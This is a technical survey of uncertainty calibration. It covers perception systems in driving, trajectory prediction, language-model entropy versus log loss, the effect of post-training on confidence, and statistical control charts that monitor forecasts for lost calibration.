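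An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates how likely a perception system is to be wrong in the current conditions. It treats the perception system as a black box, so the method also works outside driving. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), for example, applies it to blood cell classifiers.

The usual wrapper is a decision tree that divides the data by factors such as rain, darkness and distance until each group has a similar error rate. A second dataset then supplies an upper bound on the error rate in each group. Let $\hat{u}_k$ be the estimate for group $k$, $e_k$ the error rate observed in test data, and $n_k$ the number of its cases out of $N$. The calibration error is

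$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,(\hat{u}_k - e_k)^2.$$

Groups with $\hat{u}_k < e_k$ make up the overconfident part of this sum, and the other groups the underconfident part. The published results give only the total for each part, so they do not show which weather or distance was responsible for either. They also concern the wrapper's estimates, not the probabilities of the perception system inside it.

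In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues used this split to study traffic sign recognition. They added simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects to series of ten images taken as a car approached a sign. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. They then compared ways of combining the uncertainties of the individual images.

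| Combined uncertainty | Brier score | Calibration error | Overconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all values | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest value | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Highest value | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper that uses the whole series | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

Multiplying the values assumes that errors on successive images are independent. Ten images with an error rate of 8% each would then all be wrong about once in a hundred billion series. But the same dirt or haze affects the whole series, so errors tend to occur together, and almost all of the product's calibration error was therefore overconfidence. When the highest value was used instead, nearly all of the error was underconfidence. Judged by the Brier score alone, the product would be the better choice, although it is the more dangerous one in a car.

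An earlier study shows how groups that are too small can distort this split. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) used simulated street scenes in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* to compare the usual decision tree with methods whose estimates change smoothly with conditions such as distance. The usual tree had a calibration error of 0.00066, almost none of it overconfident. A soft decision tree, one of the smooth methods, had an error of 0.16238, about two thirds of it overconfident. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the smooth methods were biased towards overconfidence.

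The figures do not support this conclusion. The soft tree's calibration error nearly equals its whole Brier score of 0.16239, as one would expect if almost every case formed its own group. As with ECE, such small groups inflate the error, because even a correct estimate of 10% would count as overconfident whenever the detector was wrong and as underconfident whenever it was right. The soft tree may have been overconfident, but testing this requires larger groups of cases with similar estimates.

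### Coverage of positions on the road

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) directly tests the stated uncertainty of a network that predicts a vehicle's position over the next five seconds from three seconds of observations of the vehicle and its neighbours. The data come from drone recordings at six places on German highways.

The network gives each future position as a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so an ellipse replaces the prediction interval. Let $e$ be the difference between the true and the predicted position, and $\Sigma$ the stated covariance. The true position lies inside the ellipse with nominal level $c$ if

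$$e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le -2\log(1-c).$$

The left side is the NEES statistic from tracking, here with two dimensions. The limit is 5.99 at a nominal level of 95%, so the ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from its centre along each axis. The 1.96 standard deviations used for a single quantity would give an ellipse with only 85% coverage, so a calibrated model would look overconfident.

The 95% ellipses contained only 62% of true positions when the uncertainty came from an ensemble of five networks, and 67% when it came from dropout. The ensemble's central predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 0.44 m compared with 0.54 m for dropout, but the ensemble was more overconfident and had a slightly higher log loss (0.51 against 0.47).

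Chugh and Dorn then applied conformal prediction, using 685 separate traffic scenes to rescale the ellipses for each moment of the forecast. Coverage rose to 95.4% for the ensemble and 95.7% for dropout. The average width of the ensemble's regions increased from 1.57 to 2.11.

Before this correction, coverage was above nominal at most levels, according to the paper. This is consistent with the low coverage at 95% if the smaller ellipses are too large and the largest are too small. But the paper also describes coverage near the 95% level as close to ideal, which contradicts the measured 62% and 67%.

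These results are averages over all scenes and forecast times. Chugh and Dorn do not report coverage separately for lane changes, dense traffic or individual forecast times, so the corrected ellipses could still be too small during lane changes and too large in steady traffic. The calibration and test scenes also come from the same dataset.

### How many cases a context needs

If true coverage is $p$, the standard error of coverage measured on $n$ independent cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90% coverage, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points with 22 cases and 0.9 points with 1,000.

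An evaluator can calculate in advance how many cases are needed to detect a fall in coverage from $p_0$ to $p_1$. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall,

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% requires about 250 cases, and detecting a fall to 80% requires about 70. With 22 cases, the test raises an alarm only if there are at least six misses. It has an 80% chance of raising one only if true coverage has fallen to about 66%. The absence of an alarm in a context with so few cases is therefore weak evidence of calibration.

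For correlated frames, the effective number of cases takes the place of $n$. If each recording has $m$ frames and the hits and misses within it have a correlation of $\rho$, this number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose 1,000 frames come from 25 recordings of 40 frames each. If the correlation between frames in the same recording is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 49, and the standard error is 4.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 200.

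An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can calculate coverage separately for each recording and estimate the standard error from how much the values vary. Calibration and test data should also come from different recordings, as in the study by Gerber and colleagues, who kept each simulated sequence in one dataset. Otherwise nearly identical frames can appear in both, which makes the test too easy.

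### False alarms from many contexts

Testing each context separately makes a false alarm more likely. If an evaluator runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 perfectly calibrated contexts, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Picking out the worst result is also misleading, because among 20 calibrated contexts with 22 cases each, the lowest measured coverage would typically be about 77%.

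The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 contexts, each test uses a significance level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 520 independent cases in each context instead of 250. Patel and Jung give the same advice for safety arguments that rely on several results. They calculate that up to 6 of their 240 outcomes could be wrong by chance even if all frames were independent.

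Choosing a few contexts before looking at the results reduces this problem. An evaluator can also treat an alarm as provisional and repeat the test on new recordings from the same context. If coverage is correct there, a second test at the 5% level will raise another false alarm only about one time in 20.

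## Language models: entropy of text against log loss

Ordinary text can be used to test a language model without added labels, unlike the recordings used to test a driving system. The model predicts each word from the words before it, and the prediction can be scored against the word that actually follows. An evaluator can therefore compute log loss and entropy for any kind of writing, such as court rulings or computer code, and treat each kind as an operational context. When the model writes text itself, each new word becomes part of the input for the next, and its calibration can fail in a way that tests on human text do not reveal.

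### Next-token probabilities

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the probability of the whole text, so the log loss per token is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of this log loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the log loss of a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

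### Given text and generated text

Evaluators compare log loss with entropy in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first uses existing text, where log loss minus entropy works as in the earlier sections, with the next token as the outcome at each position.

Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, give figures that allow this calculation. They ran a small model (135 million parameters) on the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence and then on the same words in reverse order.

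| | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11.75 | 1,833.76 |
| Log loss per token | 2.46 | 7.51 |
| Entropy per token | 1.70 | 6.33 |
| Log loss minus entropy | +0.76 | +1.18 |

The model was overconfident on both versions of the text. Reversing the words raised log loss by 5.05 nats and entropy by 4.63 nats, so entropy rose by most of the amount needed to match the increase in log loss.

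Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Ahmed and colleagues also report the per-token variance that the log loss should have if the model's probabilities were right, which is 3.46 for the original text and 8.63 for the reversed text. Over 320 tokens, the average difference would then have a standard error of $\sqrt{3.46/320}=0.10$ or $\sqrt{8.63/320}=0.16$. Both measured differences are about seven standard errors from zero. However, a single famous text is weak evidence about the model's calibration on other writing.

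The other comparison involves text that the model writes. Cao and colleagues call a model entropy calibrated if

$$H(\hat p)=\mathcal{L}(p^*\,\|\,\hat p),$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the text the model generates and $\mathcal{L}(p^*\,\|\,\hat p)$ is its log loss on human text, both averaged over prompts. They report entropy minus log loss, so their signs are reversed here. When log loss minus entropy is negative, the generated text is more random than it should be and the model is underconfident.

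Splitting the difference at position $t$ shows how the two comparisons are related:

$$\mathcal{L}_t-H_t^{\text{own}}=\bigl(\mathcal{L}_t-H_t^{\text{human}}\bigr)+\bigl(H_t^{\text{human}}-H_t^{\text{own}}\bigr).$$

Here $H_t^{\text{human}}$ is the model's average entropy when people wrote the text so far, and $H_t^{\text{own}}$ is its average entropy when the model wrote it. The first bracket is the comparison on given text, and the second is the change in the model's entropy when it continues its own writing instead of a person's. The first bracket can be zero even if the model is badly calibrated when it writes.

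### Why a model's own output is a distribution shift

A model learns to predict the next token of human text, so in training the preceding tokens are almost always correct. When it generates text, more and more of its input is its own output. This is a covariate shift that the model causes, and it grows with the length of the text. One odd token makes the context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes another odd token more likely.

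*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in four models that are now obsolete. The first figure in each row is the perplexity on human text, and the second is the exponential of the generated text's entropy per word.

| Model | Human text | Generated text | Log loss minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 58.3 | 93.1 | −0.47 |
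| CNN-LSTM | 29.8 | 49.4 | −0.51 |
| Transformer | 28.1 | 34.7 | −0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 | −0.95 |

Entropy started near the log loss at the first generated word and then rose.

Cao and colleagues repeated the test on models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more. As the text got longer, log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. Position in the text is therefore a useful operational context, because a model can be well calibrated in its first sentence and underconfident a page later.

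The paper's excerpts from one model show how text reads at different entropies. Text at around 2.5 nats per token reads normally, and text at 5 to 8 nats is gibberish. The low-entropy examples are a repetitive list of storm names (0.55) and a nearly verbatim encyclopedia entry about a television episode (0.07). The encyclopedia entry's low entropy is justified if the model has memorised it.

### How low log loss can coexist with bad writing

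A model can predict human text almost as well as possible and still write badly. Suppose a model generates texts of 1,000 tokens, each with an equal chance of being written exactly as people write or made of random tokens. The model gives any human text at least half the probability that a perfect model would, so its total log loss on that text is at most $\log 2=0.69$ nats higher, or 0.0007 nats per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random text has an entropy of 10.8 nats per token. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token, the generated text averages about 6.9, so log loss minus entropy is about −3.9 nats per token.

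The problem barely affects log loss because human text never leads the model into the random part, and after a few sensible words the model's predictions are nearly perfect.

Ahmed and Singh restate a bound by Braverman and colleagues that limits how large this gap can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess log loss per token over a perfect model and $M$ the size of the vocabulary. After a small adjustment that gives every possible text some probability, the gap per token is at most

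$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

With the values from the coin example, the bound is 12.8 nats, which is more than the entropy of completely random text, so it rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens would require an excess log loss of about 0.00000004 nats per token. The bound is an upper limit and does not show that real models come near it, so the evidence for an actual gap comes from the measurements.

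### Why size helps so little

Larger language models make fewer errors per token, but Cao and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why derailments could become rarer only slowly as models grow. In it, text derails as soon as the language model produces a token that appeared only once in its training data, and entropy is higher by a constant $C$ from then on. If this happens with a small probability $q$ at each step, average entropy after $t$ steps has risen by about $qtC$. For example, with $q=0.0002$ and $C=2$ nats, average entropy is about 0.4 nats higher after 1,000 tokens.

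The value of $q$ depends on how common rare tokens are. In many texts, the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. If the training data consist of $m$ tokens with such frequencies, the probability of producing a token seen only once is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 1.5 for the programming solutions, so ten times as much data would cut this probability by more than half. For the stories, $\alpha$ was 1.11, and the reduction would be only about 21%. More data also contains new rare words, so there are always some that the model has barely seen.

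The measured effect of model size was similar. The table shows how much the calibration error changes when a model is ten times as large, calculated from the paper's approximate exponents.

| Models | Wikipedia and stories | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | About 0% | −37% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −26% | −55% |

The match supports the explanation only weakly. It rests on three datasets, and the formula does not apply to Wikipedia because it requires $\alpha$ above 1 and the measured value is 0.92. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, while the experiment compared models of different sizes. The Pythia models, for instance, were all trained on the same data.

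### Lower temperatures and lost variety

Developers avoid incoherent text by suppressing unlikely tokens, either by lowering the temperature or by sampling only from the most probable tokens. Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Entropy fell, as intended, but log loss on human text rose. They interpret this rise as a loss of diversity, because the model gives less probability to some of the things people write.

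Cutting off the tail has a more extreme effect on log loss, because a single human token outside the permitted set makes the loss infinite. Suppose the next human token falls outside the set at 1% of positions, independently of the others. A passage of 100 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, so a temperature can make the average difference between entropy and log loss zero while the errors remain. If entropy still rises with position at that temperature, the model is overconfident at the beginning of the text and underconfident at the end. Plotting log loss and entropy by position would show this.

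Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the largest models, entropy fell too far, which took them from underconfident to overconfident. The pattern did not hold in every model family. Instruction tuning appeared to increase Llama 3's calibration error, although Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how their software split text into tokens.

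### A correction that preserves log loss

In theory, a model can become entropy calibrated without a rise in log loss. The trick is to apply the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens:

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1+\alpha}}{Z_\alpha},\qquad Z_\alpha=\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1+\alpha}.$$

The log loss of $p_\alpha$ on human text is $-(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(Y)]+\log Z_\alpha$. At the $\alpha$ that minimises it, the derivative is zero, which gives

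$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log p(Y)]=\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[-\log p(Y)].$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+\alpha$ and adding $\log Z_\alpha$ turns the left side into the log loss of $p_\alpha$ and the right side into its entropy, so the two are equal. Log loss cannot be higher than before, because $\alpha=0$ is the original model. (The same steps apply to a classifier. A temperature fitted by minimising log loss makes log loss minus entropy zero on the data used for the fit.)

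The obstacle is $Z_\alpha$, which is a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment at each step,

$$\tilde p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\;e^{-\alpha_t F(x,\,y_{\le t})},$$

where $F$ is a prediction of the total entropy of the remaining text if the model chooses $y_t$. An ordinary low temperature has only the first factor. When $\alpha_t$ is positive, the second factor lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to incoherent text, even if they look plausible now. Cao and colleagues prove that if the predictions of $F$ have an average error of at most $\delta$, the calibration error per token is at most $2\delta$ plus a term for imperfect fitting of $\alpha_t$, and log loss does not increase.

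They describe the procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token. The predictors must also be very accurate. At 2.5 nats per token, the remaining 1,000 tokens of a text have a total entropy of about 2,500 nats, and a guarantee of 0.1 nats per token requires predicting this total to within 0.05 nats. Ahmed and Singh make the idea more practical by looking only a limited number of tokens ahead, and only for candidates with a realistic chance of selection.

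### How post-training changes confidence in answers

When questions have a correct answer, we can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy in the usual way. Most assistants start as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers or train it to produce answers that people prefer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

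The training objective affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several training methods on one model, Qwen3-4B, with identical data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning made calibration worse, as did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, a proper score, so the best strategy is to state the true probabilities. Preference training has a different optimum. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in a share $s$ of comparisons. With the standard penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, the optimal probabilities satisfy

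$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the original model gives both answers the same probability, 60% of raters prefer A, and $\beta$ is 0.05 (the value in the Qwen3 study), the ratio is $1.5^{20}\approx 3{,}300$. The trained model should then choose A 99.97% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses a similar result to argue that preference training produces high confidence regardless of accuracy. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

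Benchmark scoring rules can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They also found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the GPT-4 report had included them.

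Any such test has to specify which kind of confidence it measures, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write "I am 95% sure" far too often, or the reverse. Users usually see only the written statement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

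### Confidence that hardly changes between subjects

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration carries over from one set of questions to another. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets: ARC-Challenge (harder science questions), SciQ (also science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The last column shows the ECE after fine-tuning on the tested dataset itself.

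| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.81% | 6.54% | 99% | 6.54% |
| SciQ | 92.43% | 6.72% | 99% | 6.42% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.81% | 18.25% | 98% | 17.24% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.07% | 25.42% | 97% | – |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence again equals accuracy plus ECE. This sum stayed between 97 and 99% while accuracy ranged from 72 to 93%. Because confidence varied so little, entropy would also have been a poor warning of the errors on CommonsenseQA.

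The change of dataset itself added only 0.3 percentage points to the ECE on SciQ and 1.0 on ARC-Challenge. Most of the overconfidence on ARC-Challenge was therefore present without a shift. For CommonsenseQA, the table does not show how much of the error comes from the shift and how much from question difficulty.

These results seem to contradict the good calibration of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, but overtraining could explain the difference. Xie and colleagues found that ECE reached its minimum early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. On new questions, average log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, but a model that has memorised its training answers can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain.

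Their remedy penalises the model for moving away from the predictions and internal features of an early version of itself. It reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge to 3.60% when the model trained on that dataset, but only to 9.25% when it trained on ARC-Easy. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell to 12.48%. The benefit partly carried over to shifted data, and with most of the overtraining removed, the effect of the shift itself became visible.

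### Many wordings of one answer

Token probabilities become misleading when an answer can take many forms. Consider a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "10 cents" | 0.30 | 10 cents |
| "$0.10" | 0.25 | 10 cents |
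| "ten cents" | 0.20 | 10 cents |
| "a dime" | 0.15 | 10 cents |
| "5 cents" | 0.10 | 5 cents |

The entropy over wordings is 1.54 nats. The first four answers mean the same thing, so the two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats. The remaining 1.22 nats are uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. A shift towards users who expect longer or more casual answers could raise the entropy over wordings without changing the meaning of the model's answers.

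To estimate the entropy over meanings, researchers sample several answers and group those that imply each other. They can use a second language model to check whether one answer implies another, as Liang and colleagues explain. The implication has to hold in both directions, because "10 cents" implies "less than a dollar" but not the reverse.

A model can have low entropy over meanings and still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give an example of a mathematical question on which a model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result. In the bat-and-ball example, the correct meaning has a log loss of 2.30, so log loss minus entropy is +1.98. Averaging this difference over many questions in one subject would show whether the model is overconfident there. If the correct meaning never appears among the samples, its estimated probability is zero and its log loss is infinite, so the calculation needs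 many samples or a minimum probability for unseen answers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The paper's theory predicts this calibration when a model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A model that reasons step by step often cannot do this, because its answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. As predicted, reasoning before the answer broke the calibration in the experiments.

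### What coverage can mean for free text

For short answers, coverage works as it does for a classifier, except that the prediction sets contain meanings instead of classes. In the example, the 90% set contains only "10 cents", which is wrong, while the 95% set also contains the correct answer. Conformal prediction could set the cut-off from past questions, but its guarantee would hold only if new questions resembled them.

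This method can include only meanings that appear in the samples, whatever the cut-off. A correct meaning with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples. The set may therefore need an extra entry for "none of these", and the evaluator should report how often the method uses it.

Cao and colleagues use "coverage" in another sense when they call log loss a coverage metric. A model has low log loss only if its distribution covers the range of things people write. This kind of coverage has no nominal level, so it can't show whether a model is over- or underconfident.

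An essay or a long report has no single correct meaning that a prediction set could contain. An evaluator can instead split the text into separate claims, group them by stated confidence and check what share of each group is true. This tests the calibration of the claims but does not account for important facts that the text leaves out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text an unsolved problem.

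## A control chart that watches for lost calibration

The evaluations so far used complete sets of forecasts and outcomes, but the operator of a running system receives outcomes one at a time and wants to know soon after the model loses calibration. If the operator repeats an ordinary test, each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten looks at a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raised the overall rate to 21%. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each look to 0.5% reduced the overall rate to 3%, but this correction requires a fixed number of looks.

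Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, an industrial quality-control method from 1954. Their version needs only the stated probabilities and a record of whether each event happened.

### How the chart adds up evidence

The user first specifies the kind of miscalibration to look for. If the model states a probability $p$, the alternative is that the true probability is

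$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}},\qquad \log\frac{g(p)}{1-g(p)}=\log\delta+\gamma\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The second form shows that the alternative multiplies the log odds of a probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $\gamma$ (a change of scale) and adds $\log\delta$ (a shift). The forecasts are calibrated when $\delta=\gamma=1$.

Each outcome then adds the log-likelihood ratio of the alternative to calibration:

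$$W_t=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{g(p_t)}{p_t} & \text{if the event happened,}\\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-g(p_t)}{1-p_t} & \text{if it did not,}\end{cases}\qquad S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t).$$

The chart gives an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Franck and colleagues run four versions, each looking for one change.

| Chart | Setting | True frequency for forecasts of 0.9 | True frequency for forecasts of 0.1 |
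|---|---|---|---|
| Scale down | $\gamma=1/2$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Scale up | $\gamma=2$ | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Shift up | $\delta=2$ | 0.947 | 0.182 |
| Shift down | $\delta=1/2$ | 0.818 | 0.053 |

The scale-down chart tests for overconfidence, where the true frequencies are less extreme than the forecasts. The scale-up chart tests for underconfidence. A shift produces both, so when the event becomes more common, forecasts of 0.9 are underconfident and forecasts of 0.1 are overconfident. Prior probability shift has exactly this form. For the earlier diagnostic model, the fall in disease frequency from 10% to 2% corresponds to $\delta=0.18$.

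### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's confidence is always 0.9, and the scale-down chart tests this against an accuracy of 0.75. A correct answer adds $\log(0.75/0.9)=-0.18$ and an error adds $\log(0.25/0.1)=+0.92$, so one error offsets about five correct answers.

If true accuracy is 0.75, the sum rises by about 0.09 per case on average, so it takes roughly 43 cases to climb from 0 to a threshold of 4. The exact average number of cases is somewhat lower because the sum cannot fall below zero.

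| True accuracy | Average change per case, before the floor at zero | Average number of cases until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (calibrated) | −0.07 | about 1,000 |
| 0.85 | −0.02 | about 170 |
| 0.75 | +0.09 | about 37 |

Without the floor at zero, 1,000 calibrated cases would take the sum to about −72, and it would then take nearly 800 overconfident cases to return to zero. The table also shows that even a calibrated model eventually triggers an alarm, so the threshold only sets how often. Overconfidence milder than the chart's alternative takes much longer to detect. The sum tends to rise only when accuracy is below 0.834, so at higher accuracies an alarm depends on an unlucky run of errors.

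Franck and colleagues recalculate the alarm limit at each step instead of using a fixed threshold. They simulate 5,000 outcomes from the stated probabilities, calculate the sums that a calibrated model could have reached without an earlier alarm, and set the limit so that a chosen share of those sums exceeds it. Because the limit adapts to the forecasts, a run of forecasts near 0.5 and a run near 0.99 have different limits but the same false-alarm rate.

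They tested this on simulated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step. At that rate, a calibrated model should set off an alarm every 200 steps on average, and the simulated averages were 205 to 234. With one outcome per step, the charts detected halved log odds after 28 steps on average and doubled log odds after 43. Three outcomes per step reduced these delays to 16 and 18 steps. But in every case the chart's alternative matched the simulated change exactly, and an operator cannot count on such a match.

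### Birds and aeroplanes enter the stream

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and a network that classified them as vehicles or animals. Its raw scores were extremely overconfident. The best-fitting correction had $\gamma=0.17$ and $\delta=0.89$, so a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponded to a true frequency of only about 66%. Franck and colleagues applied this correction before monitoring the scores.

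When the network had trained on all ten kinds of object, the chart gave no alarm in 7,500 images. In a second run, the team removed birds and aeroplanes from the training and recalibration data. The first 3,500 monitored images contained neither, and the chart stayed below its limit. Both appeared from image 3,501 onward, and the scale-down chart gave an alarm at image 3,533, a delay of 33 images.

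The paper gives conflicting accounts of these images. One caption describes an even mix of familiar and unfamiliar kinds after the change, which would mean the alarm came after about 16 unfamiliar images, but another caption gives 47. The discussion also describes fitting the correction to the monitored data so that the chart would start calibrated. If the team did this, the lack of alarms in the first part is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A single run also cannot establish the average delay.

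Only two of the four charts, scale-down and shift-up, detected the change. The scale-down chart raised an alarm because the network was overconfident on unfamiliar images. The shift-up alarm means that vehicles were more common than the forecasts implied, perhaps because the network mistook aeroplanes for animals more often than birds for vehicles. An operator using only one of the other two charts would have missed the failure. Running all four charts in every context catches more kinds of failure but also produces more false alarms, just as testing many contexts separately does.

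After an alarm, Franck and colleagues advise looking for the cause instead of simply recalibrating. Recalibration would restore the average match between forecasts and outcomes, but the network would still not recognise aeroplanes.

### Competing detectors

Franck and colleagues did not compare their chart with another detector, and knew of none that monitors calibration without access to the model's internals. However, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) had already proposed a related method, a set of tests that remain valid whenever the user stops monitoring. The tests work like a series of bets against the claim that the forecasts are calibrated. If the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the initial stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur, but not the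 chance of ever having one.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the same principle to detect changes in calibration, and compares its detector, PITMonitor, with seven standard ones. Each of the 10,000 simulated data streams had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows the results for a sudden change that affected all inputs.

| Detector | Detected the change | False alarm first | Average delay (cases) |
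|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 96.2% | 3.8% | 77 |
| ADWIN | 99.1% | 0.9% | 27 |
| HDDM_A | 94.0% | 6.0% | 60 |
| DDM | 90.8% | 9.2% | 405 |
| HDDM_W | 9.4% | 90.5% | 15 |
| EDDM | 8.7% | 91.3% | 344 |
| KSWIN | 2.9% | 97.1% | 16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1 |

Page-Hinkley is mathematically a CUSUM chart, as Franck and colleagues point out, yet it did worst. Farran ran the seven competing methods with a software library's default settings, so their results reflect unsuitable thresholds more than the methods themselves.

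ADWIN did best here, but it monitors prediction errors, not stated uncertainty, so it would miss a change in which a model's intervals shrink while its errors stay the same. PITMonitor would detect this change because it records where each outcome falls within its predictive distribution. But it responds to any change, including an improvement, and it doesn't detect miscalibration present from the start. After an alarm, the user has to inspect the recorded positions to find the direction of the error, as with a rank histogram. When the change began in one region of the inputs and spread, PITMonitor's average delay was 1,919 cases, compared with 115 for ADWIN.

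Strict control of false alarms can also leave real changes undetected. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) applied a betting-type monitor to a robot's 90% prediction regions. The monitor raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs under the strongest of three levels of drift.

### Rare events blur shift and scale

If nearly all forecasts are close together, the charts cannot be used to distinguish a shift in the log odds from a change in their scale. Suppose every forecast is about 2% and the event happens in 12.5% of cases. Halving the log odds (a change of scale) or multiplying the odds by seven (a shift) would each turn 2% into 12.5%.

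Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, addresses this problem for models that predict which borrowers will pay off a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, and the overall level of the model's predictions becomes wrong even if the model still distinguishes likely from unlikely cases as well as before. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments in each month as given and tests only which loans were repaid. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers repay early, a shift common to all log odds changes the probability of every possible group of 300 by the same factor. That factor cancels when the total is fixed at 300, leaving only the scale of the log odds, which Xu calls the slope.

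The precaution matters because slope estimates made with the level held fixed mostly reflected the level (correlation −0.96). Franck and colleagues' scale charts also hold the level fixed, so a change in level could trigger an alarm when events are rare.

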